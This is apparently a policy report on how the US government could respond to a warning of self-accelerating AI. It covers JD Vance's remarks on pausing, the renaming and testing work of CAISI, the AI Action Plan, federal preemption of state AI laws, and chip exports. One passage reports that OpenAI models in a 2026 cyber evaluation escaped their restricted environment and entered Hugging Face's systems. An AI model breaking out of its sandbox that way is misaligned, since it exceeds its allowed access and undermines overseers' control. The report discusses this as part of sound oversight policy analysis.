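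Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way short of the killer machines of the *Terminator* films. Vance said he didn't know, partly because of the arms race. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves enslaved to AI under Chinese control. He then said that the Church, unlike the American government, was equipped to provide full moral leadership on the changes AI would bring.

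Vance had some idea of what Douthat meant, because earlier in the May 2025 conversation he said he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent guests. The paper was *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In it, AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously while the United States and China race. In one ending, the American project keeps racing and AI kills almost everyone, while in the other the project slows down long enough to make its systems safe.

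Vance's own worries, however, were more about loneliness, and about millions of teenagers talking to chatbots that did not serve their interests, than about jobs. He doubted that AI would cause mass unemployment and pointed to bank tellers, whose numbers had grown after cash machines arrived.

When Douthat asked whether the government could pause, Vance did not refuse. He treated a pause as a serious possibility, which he had not done in his Paris speech, but he never said whether the government should pause. His one stated objection was that China might continue. A pause that both countries could verify would address that objection, though he did not propose one or promise to support it.

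The objection also has a gap. Douthat's question supposed that AI was already slipping out of control. In that case, carrying on might not leave Americans in charge either. The choice is between two dangers, and their relative size depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the United States is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. A three-month pause, which gives engineers time to fix the problem, has a 2% chance of handing China a lasting lead. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the pause is clearly better. If fixing the problem takes two years, and the chance of a lasting Chinese lead rises to 20%, it is worse. (China's own AI might also get out of control, which would make a pause by one country less useful.)

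In his answer, Vance treated every pause as having the same downside and did not consider that, with a large lead, the United States might be able to pause briefly without falling behind.

### Has his position changed since?

The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for stronger regulation. On 14 September, Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many leading companies "begging the government to regulate them" (quoted in The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*). He said it seemed like a Trojan horse.

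That headline overstates what Vance said. According to a longer account in the Egyptian outlet El Balad, taken from CNN, he said that AI was one of the administration's concerns, that it obviously carried risks as well as benefits, and that the government should regulate it intelligently. He also said that the United States was in a long race with China and had to act sensibly but stay in front. He told Americans not to be afraid, a message that Sunil (2026) put in the headline of *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

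Vance had voiced this suspicion of large companies before. In Paris he had said that the loudest demands for regulation very often came from firms that already led the market, and that governments should ask who would benefit. He had said much the same at a Senate hearing in July 2024, before he was vice president. He is right about some rules. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that a testing requirement costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue can easily absorb that, while a start-up with $25 million may have to close. The large company could support the rule simply because it hurts smaller competitors.

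The argument is weaker against a pause that applies only to the most capable models, because such a pause would hurt the leaders most and give their rivals time to catch up. It also has little force against a warning from METR or the government's own testing centre, neither of which sells AI. Still, a laboratory would probably be the first to know that its AI was accelerating, and Vance has told people for more than two years to be wary when laboratories ask for rules. He would be more likely to believe a warning if someone outside the industry confirmed it, or if the company had already given something up because of it.

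Vance's tone on work has changed. In Paris he promised workers higher wages and accused AI executives of missing the point when they talked about replacing people. In June 2026, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might become policy. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on workers. By early December, the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty was reporting a speech at Samford University in Alabama in which Vance said that robots would not take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country. He also said superintelligence could bring either widespread prosperity or extreme inequality, depending on what Americans decided.

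When Vance said "superintelligence", he may have meant AI in general, including ordinary chatbots and robots, because the White House has used "super intelligence" as its official name for AI of any kind since 29 September. The danger he described was economic, and a government could address it through taxes, wages or labour law without slowing AI research.

There is much less to compare on loss of control. In September Vance accepted that AI had risks but did not say whether loss of control was one of them. He appears to have made no public statement about Anthropic's November declaration or on behalf of the Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that Trump announced in October. He also does not seem to have returned to Douthat's question, so "I don't know" remains his most direct answer.

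## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed?

In Washington the obvious body to give Vance outside confirmation of a warning is CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute.

The Biden administration founded the institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards for industry. Like NIST, the institute didn't regulate AI companies. It could test a company's unreleased model only if the company agreed, and it could not block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements in 2024. The institute also published safety benchmarks and ran a consortium on responsible AI development, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

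One of its first tests was closely related to self-accelerating AI. The American institute and its British counterpart (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyber attacks, safeguards, and software and AI development. In the last area, the American testers asked the model to improve other machine-learning models. On a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best human result), it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model. The institutes published the results on 19 November 2024, the same day that the USCC called for a race to AGI. In December they published similar tests of OpenAI's o1, including tests of AI development, and NIST reported that OpenAI had received the findings before releasing the model.

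### What did Lutnick keep, add and drop?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name and six tasks on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The complaint fits the institute badly, because the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

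| Lutnick's task for CAISI | At the old institute | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidelines on safety more broadly | Kept, but narrower |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and test for national security risks such as cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Voluntary agreements and tests, including tests of AI development | Kept, but AI development is not on the list |
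| Assess American and foreign AI, the spread of foreign AI and the state of competition | No clear equivalent | Added |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No clear equivalent | Added |
| Work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | A joint task force on national security testing, from November 2024 | Kept |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards | Cooperation with allied governments | New purpose |
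| None | Watermarks to identify AI-made content; the consortium on responsible development | Dropped from the list |

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports a 2024 description of the old institute's aims by its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, which included its interest in watermarks. In an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) thought Lutnick had kept the commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory, because it promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them limiting innovators.

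The additions show the dominance posture most clearly. The sixth task makes CAISI, which measures the dangers of AI, also represent the United States against foreign rules on AI. This could make other governments slower to trust a warning from CAISI that an American model was dangerous.

### Is automated AI research a "demonstrable" risk?

Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable risks" might mean only risks that have already caused harm. In that case, automated AI research would not qualify until it had caused serious harm.

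His own examples count against this reading. CAISI can study biosecurity without waiting for an AI-designed epidemic, because it is enough to show in a laboratory that a model gives dangerous help. By the same standard, CAISI could show that a model can carry out AI research, as the old institute had begun to do. The words "such as" also indicate that his list is not exhaustive.

A test in which a model writes a working cyber attack more or less demonstrates the risk. The risk is harder to demonstrate when a model designs a better training method, because that result is useful and the danger depends on a forecast about what happens when thousands of copies do this with little supervision. An official who disliked the forecast could say that nobody had demonstrated any risk.

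Loss of control has become easier to demonstrate since Lutnick wrote. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI models in a cyber evaluation in July 2026 escaped their restricted environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This loss of control was small but real, and it should count even under the narrow reading.

CAISI's stated priorities hardly changed in response. In March 2026 its chief of staff presented five focus areas, on slides from NIST (2026): spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment for American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. That autumn the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of Trump's September order on official terminology. TechRadar's *Elon Musk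 is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order. In late November, two weeks after Anthropic's declaration, the task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page was almost word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI" and the same three examples of a demonstrable risk.

### What has CAISI tested since?

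Most of what CAISI has published concerns Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and again in April 2026. Between those evaluations, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's new model was the most capable from China but still behind the leading American models.

Its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, shows how it works. The testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own cloud servers, then compared it with American models whose developers had switched off some safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent:

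| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| Competition mathematics for schools | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

The mathematics and science tests are now too easy to distinguish the models, but the programming and cyber tests still show a large gap. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop cyber attacks in ten tests.

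This is good evidence of the size of the American lead, which any president deciding whether to pause would want to know. If the testers are right, the United States was about half a year ahead of the best Chinese open-weight model in the summer of 2026, though China may have better models that are not open-weight.

CAISI's work on American models is mostly private. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these built on earlier partnerships, renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. A developer can still refuse to take part or ignore the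 results.

### Did the government lose capacity?

Arguably, little changed except the name. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer, for its July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. It has agreements with more companies than the old institute had. Its funding has not fallen either, though it was already scarce.

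Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 by including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. In January, White House science director Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The White House later requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Action Plan asks of it.

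The main evidence that the government lost capacity comes from 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. When OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that summer, their safety documents listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because companies choose what to publish and some American findings may be secret.

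In June, soon after Trump gave classified testing of AI's cyber abilities to other agencies, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open results help American researchers, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where they were unsafe. A supporter of American dominance can therefore want a strong testing centre, at least for examining Chinese models.

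The ban was not complete, since NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July. But that assessment covered a Chinese model, and a warning about Anthropic or OpenAI would depend on results for American models.

On balance, the government lost little from the renaming itself. It kept most of its ability to test models, but about a year after Lutnick's announcement it lost stable leadership and much of its ability to share the results. The new name did little to predict those losses. Removing a director and restricting what a testing programme can report are also stronger signals than a new name, because the government gave up expertise and public trust by doing so.

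### Could CAISI detect or confirm a warning?

CAISI publishes no measure of how far AI has automated AI research. Its GLM-5.2 assessment covers cyber attacks, software, science, mathematics, security and safeguards, but has no test in which a model tries to build or improve another model. CAISI may run such tests privately on American models. The idea is unlikely to be new to its staff, because Christiano led its safety work before giving his own warning.

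Even a good private test could show that a model can do AI research, but not how much research the company has handed over to it or whether progress has sped up as a result. METR relied on its access inside Anthropic to estimate the speed-up. In an August 2026 report, IFP proposed that companies disclose measures such as how often people review the AI's work and how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments. It also suggested placing CAISI staff inside the laboratories.

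CAISI has one tool that could reveal an acceleration. It combines results from many tests into a single scale of capability, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (even odds), a model that scores 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time (odds of ten to one). Suppose, hypothetically, that the best American models had been gaining 400 points a year and then gained 400 in six months. CAISI would see that the pace had doubled without relying on a laboratory's own figures. But it would not know whether AI, more computing power or better data had caused the change, and it would see the change late if the laboratory kept its best models to itself.

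In August 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill the gap. Whitesides' press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, claims that the government has "no reliable way to track" how fast these internal capabilities are growing. CAISI's published work gives no reason to doubt this, though the bill's sponsors have an incentive to overstate the gap.

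The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would require two new terms in every testing agreement CAISI signs. Every test before release would have to cover a model's ability to do AI research on its own. The developer would also have to disclose, if asked, how much it had used AI to build the model, including an estimate of the work that no person had reviewed. According to MeriTalk, Harrigan's office told reporters that participation would stay voluntary. A laboratory with something to hide could therefore refuse to sign, and CAISI would lose the access it has now. There is no sign that Congress has passed the bill.

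If CAISI confirmed a warning, the White House would probably hear of it quickly. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some people thought this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. IFP had also wanted CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official, but it wanted the centre to be free to advise the rest of the government and the companies too. Under the informal arrangement, the president's advisers could learn that AI was accelerating itself and decide to do nothing, and Congress might not find out.

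## What does the AI Action Plan tell the government to do?

Advisers who received a warning would probably look first at the administration's own AI strategy. It began when Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote human well-being, economic competitiveness and national security. A president who came to think that uncontrolled AI threatened all three goals could therefore slow it down and still claim to be following the order. Trump did not define dominance or say how to measure it.

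Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He also gave three of his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The White House published it on 23 July, a day after the deadline.

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares AI to the space race and calls the plan "our roadmap to victory". Kratsios signed it with Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, David Sacks, and national security adviser, Marco Rubio. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The usual count is more than 90 recommended actions, but *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counts 103. The law firm McDermott notes in *White House releases “America’s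 AI Action Plan”* that these are nonbinding goals. An agency can carry them out only with its existing legal powers and the money Congress gives it.

### What would speed AI up?

The first pillar begins with deregulation. The White House wanted its budget office to work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to review investigations that began under Biden and seek changes to past settlements that unduly burden AI innovation. It also called for a "try-first" culture in slow-moving fields such as healthcare, where regulators would let companies test AI in special programmes.

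The second pillar is mostly about data centres and electricity. A company that needs a federal permit for a data centre may have to wait for an environmental review. If the project is likely to do significant harm, the agency writes a full impact statement, which can take years. If the agency is unsure, it writes a shorter assessment. If projects of that kind normally do no significant harm, the agency can apply a "categorical exclusion" and skip both. The White House recommended new exclusions for data centres. It also wanted every eligible data centre to use FAST-41, a scheme from 2015 in which agencies agree on a public timetable for a large project's permits. FAST-41 makes delays visible but doesn't waive any environmental law.

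For electricity, the White House recommended keeping existing power stations open, getting more out of existing power lines, and connecting reliable new sources such as nuclear and geothermal plants. It said American generating capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid had grown quickly.

Under the third pillar, the government would help American companies sell whole packages of chips, models, software and standards to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The White House argued that countries that could not buy from America would turn to its rivals. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a set of comments on the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and that a public call for dominance will not reassure them.

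Two less prominent recommendations matter more for a warning of self-accelerating AI. The White House encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". If a developer released the weights of a model that could do AI research, nobody could recall them. The plan also recommended that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This is the closest the plan comes to emergency preparation for advanced AI, and the agreements are meant to let the military use more AI.

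### What would help the government see or contain danger?

The White House recommended that CAISI and other agencies work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks. It named cyber attacks, new security vulnerabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It argued that because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in American models probably show what adversaries will soon have. An official can accept this argument and still believe that American models are perfectly safe in American hands.

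The White House acknowledged that these models' inner workings are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain a particular answer. It therefore asked the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to start a programme on interpretability (how models work inside), control (keeping them under human direction) and robustness (making them withstand attacks). The stated reason was that military commanders can't rely on a system they can't predict. The research would be just as useful after a warning of self-accelerating AI, when a president would want to know whether engineers could still understand and direct the system.

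The White House recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies help AI developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees. It also called for technical standards to help government data centres withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. Good security would make a pause easier to justify, because a pause achieves much less if a rival can steal the paused model and continue developing it.

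Federal agencies would add AI failures to their incident response playbooks for cyber attacks, and a new centre would let companies share information about AI threats to critical infrastructure. These measures are meant to limit damage after something goes wrong. Self-acceleration might not look like an incident, because every system could be working as its developers intended, but faster.

The strictest recommendation would require every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check both orders and customers. The government would enforce this rather than take suppliers' word for it. The White House recommended no comparable requirement for AI developers.

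This half of the plan won praise from people who worry about advanced AI. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) was particularly excited by the testing, interpretability and security proposals. He liked the incident response measures because they prepare the country for an emergency without directly burdening companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, listed several of its own proposals that had made it into the plan, including checks on where exported chips end up. But IAPS adviser Peter Wildeford called the plan "just the beginning" in the institute's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, and said success would depend on careful implementation.

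The plan's main weakness is that it relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* notes that better tests help only if companies test their models, which they had no duty to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) strongly supported the plan, calling it "a breath of fresh air", but raised the same problem. It described very powerful, autonomous AI as plausible within 18 months and argued that laboratories should not have the option of withholding or delaying relevant information. When Anthropic made its declaration in November 2026, within those 18 months, it could still choose what to tell CAISI.

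### Does it mention AGI or a reason to slow down?

The AI Action Plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), never uses the words "AGI" or "superintelligence" and never mentions AI that carries out AI research. The closest passages concern automated laboratories for fields such as chemistry and biology, AI tools in chip factories, and new "paradigms" in AI that Americans should discover first. The White House set no condition under which anyone should slow down.

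METR had raised the subject in March 2025. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked the White House to lead the creation of standards for how and when developers measure automated AI research, along with a model's ability to work alone for long periods and to get around human control. It also asked the government to prepare for interventions in AI development in case future circumstances called for them. The plan included neither request, but that is weak evidence of a deliberate refusal, because the White House received more than 10,000 public comments and could not have used them all.

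Critics with different politics noticed the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology welcomed much of the plan but called its treatment of AI's future power a missed opportunity. *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, a commentary from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, said the plan did not seriously engage with how to govern AGI or superintelligence. Two law professors went further in Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), arguing that the plan makes it more likely that AGI will emerge before its developers are ready to contain it. They would be right if the plan's permits and power stations speed up AGI more than its research speeds up safety work. Nobody has measured either effect, and the companies were already spending heavily before the plan came out.

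The plan gives no agency the job of watching for self-acceleration and doesn't require anyone to tell the president about any result, so officials would have to improvise after a warning. An adviser who favoured speed could cite almost any page of the plan, but one who favoured a slowdown could cite only a line in the introduction about monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks".

The plan's silence does not show that the White House had ruled out a slowdown. The plan lists near-term tasks, and a president can depart from it at any time. It may also avoid the word "AGI" because many Republicans and executives distrust the term, and may support the relevant research under other names. Researchers at IAPS read it roughly this way, and discussed several of its recommendations as promising answers to AGI risks. The silence is therefore better evidence of how prepared the government was than of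 what Trump would choose.

### What did Trump sign and say that day?

Trump signed three executive orders along with the plan. Unlike the plan, they bind federal agencies.

- In "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", he told agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and stay ideologically neutral. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee notes that developers can comply by publishing certain information, such as their evaluations.
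- In "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", he created a programme to help companies sell packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad.
- In "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", he eased federal rules and offered financial support for projects that need more than 100 megawatts of power or have $500 million from their main sponsor. He also revoked Biden's own order on AI infrastructure, then six months old, as the legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* record.

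Trump thus gave legal force to recommendations on exports, permits and ideology, but not to those on testing, interpretability or laboratory security. This suggests that the first group was a higher priority for him, but it is not conclusive. CAISI and DARPA could start much of their work without a new order, while changing permit rules across many agencies is much harder without one.

Trump signed the orders at a summit in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the hosts were the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together technology investors and politicians, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-presents. In his speech, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. He compared AI to a baby that the country had to let thrive and not stop with foolish rules. He also said he disliked the word "artificial", 14 months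 before the White House adopted the term "super intelligence". Most of what he told this friendly audience committed him to little, but he also asked for a single federal standard in place of 50 state ones, and he later put considerable effort into getting it.

### What had agencies done by late 2026?

On 14 January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan with Kratsios as the only witness. The Wilson Center reports that he summed up the plan in three priorities, none of which is about detecting danger: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

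By then agencies had started with what they could fund or announce quickly. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, it was also putting $75 million into open AI models for science, and Nvidia was adding $77 million. In July 2026 GovCIO's *One Year Later* described several larger programmes, including the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, which had passed 1.5 million users.

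The Wilson Center made the most careful count. As of 27 August 2026, it judged that agencies had completed 7 of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun 9. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public records, and some of those may involve secret work. The details show how much "partly" covers:

| Recommendation | What officials had done | What the Wilson Center did not find |
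|---|---|---|
| Export packages | Received 78 applications | A selected package or a financing commitment |
| Faster permits | Admitted the first data centres to FAST-41 | Evidence of shorter waits |
| Data centres on federal land | Chosen four sites for a first round, from 16 candidates | A completed data centre |
| Electricity grid | Offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades; told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their connection rules | New transmission capacity |
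| Testing of frontier models | Published evaluations of several Chinese models | Evidence that agencies use the results |
| High-security computing | Drafted basic recommendations; Trump ordered a roadmap | Measures of how much agencies use secure systems |
| DNA screening | Kept a framework from 2024 | The new enforcement system or a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers |

The Wilson Center found that departments made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and the least on those that needed construction, money from Congress or agreement with others. Power stations, for example, take years to build under any president. The pattern holds in both halves of the plan, so slow progress on safety does not prove that officials neglected it. The biosecurity result is harder to excuse, because the White House could have written most of the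 new rules without building anything.

The plan also seems to have been a poor guide to what the White House did in a crisis. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient after big advances in AI's cyber abilities, but that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan.

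### Can Washington override state AI laws?

Since Washington required little of AI companies, states wrote their own rules. A trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 131 of them. The group estimated that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. This figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

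Republicans in Congress first tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Three weeks later, the Action Plan proposed something milder. Agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, but would not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation.

Reactions differed over how much had changed. Bullock praised the White House for rejecting the broad moratorium, and noted that states received hardly any AI-related federal money that they could lose. Chilukuri, writing for CNAS, expected that funding to grow as AI spread through government. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that parts of the moratorium were coming back, and accused the White House of ignoring well-documented harms. A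 lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told MeriTalk that Trump was going beyond any law Congress had passed. The Federation of American Scientists liked the plan's research proposals but shared the critics' concern about its approach to state rules.

On 11 December 2025 Trump took a much harder line. His order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), again made dominance the policy, this time through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. He used four kinds of pressure:

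1. **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
2. **Money.** The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the money left in a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed.
3. **Agencies.** The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws. The FTC would explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers.
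4. **Legislation.** Two advisers would draft a bill to override conflicting state laws, but not those on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

He needed all this because a president cannot cancel a state law. Congress can override one by statute, an agency can if Congress has given it the power, and a court can strike one down if it is unconstitutional. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, made this objection within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

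The results in 2026 were mixed. The Justice Department created its task force in January, and in March the White House asked Congress for a national standard. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that relies mainly on notifying consumers. In July the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's original one. Connecticut passed a broad AI law anyway, over the industry's objections. The White House thus changed at least one state's law without winning a case, although Colorado may have had its own reasons.

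Trump's main targets were compliance costs and what he calls ideological bias, so the campaign does not show that he would ignore evidence of AI getting out of control. But it could make a warning less likely to reach the public. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is where self-accelerating AI would probably first appear. In the December order, Trump told the commerce secretary to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. His list of exemptions did not include laws on catastrophic risk, but he left room to add more.

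Some opponents of his campaign agree that catastrophic risk is a federal job. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that in November the National Governors Association called for the federal government to oversee national and international risks while states govern AI's uses in areas they already oversee. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made a similar distinction at a debate on 1 December. But Congress had not yet passed a law to set up federal oversight of catastrophic risk. If the federal government removed state disclosure rules before Congress did so, no American government would require laboratories to report self-acceleration.

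Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to solve both problems together. According to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), their June 2026 draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years and put existing federal programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

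The length of the ban drew criticism too. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, replied that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, and that some might stop offering services in certain states.

After the Democrats' victory in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal law gave developers ten days to report an incident, for example, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow thirty. Lau and colleagues report that she also planned to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and might go ahead without Obernolte. They put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate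 and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Trahan would therefore need some Republican senators, and probably Trump's consent, to make laboratories disclose that their AI was helping to build its successors.

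## Have chip exports and military policy matched the words?

Trump's orders make AI dominance the policy but don't define it. The word can cover at least four aims, so officials who all wanted dominance could disagree sharply about how to respond to a warning.

| Aim | Likely response to a warning | Chip policy that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI first | Hurry, guard the leading laboratories against theft and give them more computing power | Keep the best chips in America |
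| Sell American AI worldwide | Keep products on sale, reassure foreign buyers and resist limits that might send them elsewhere | Export as much as possible, perhaps even to China |
| Adopt AI fastest in the military | Get the newest models into service on the government's terms | Put military orders first |
| Deny China computing power | Tighten export controls, with more room to slow down afterwards | Sell China little, and watch who rents chips abroad |

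Denying China computing power leaves room for a slowdown because China needs longer to catch up when it is short of chips. Export decisions help to tell the aims apart because refusing a sale costs American companies money, while approving one may shrink the country's lead.

### What has Washington let companies sell?

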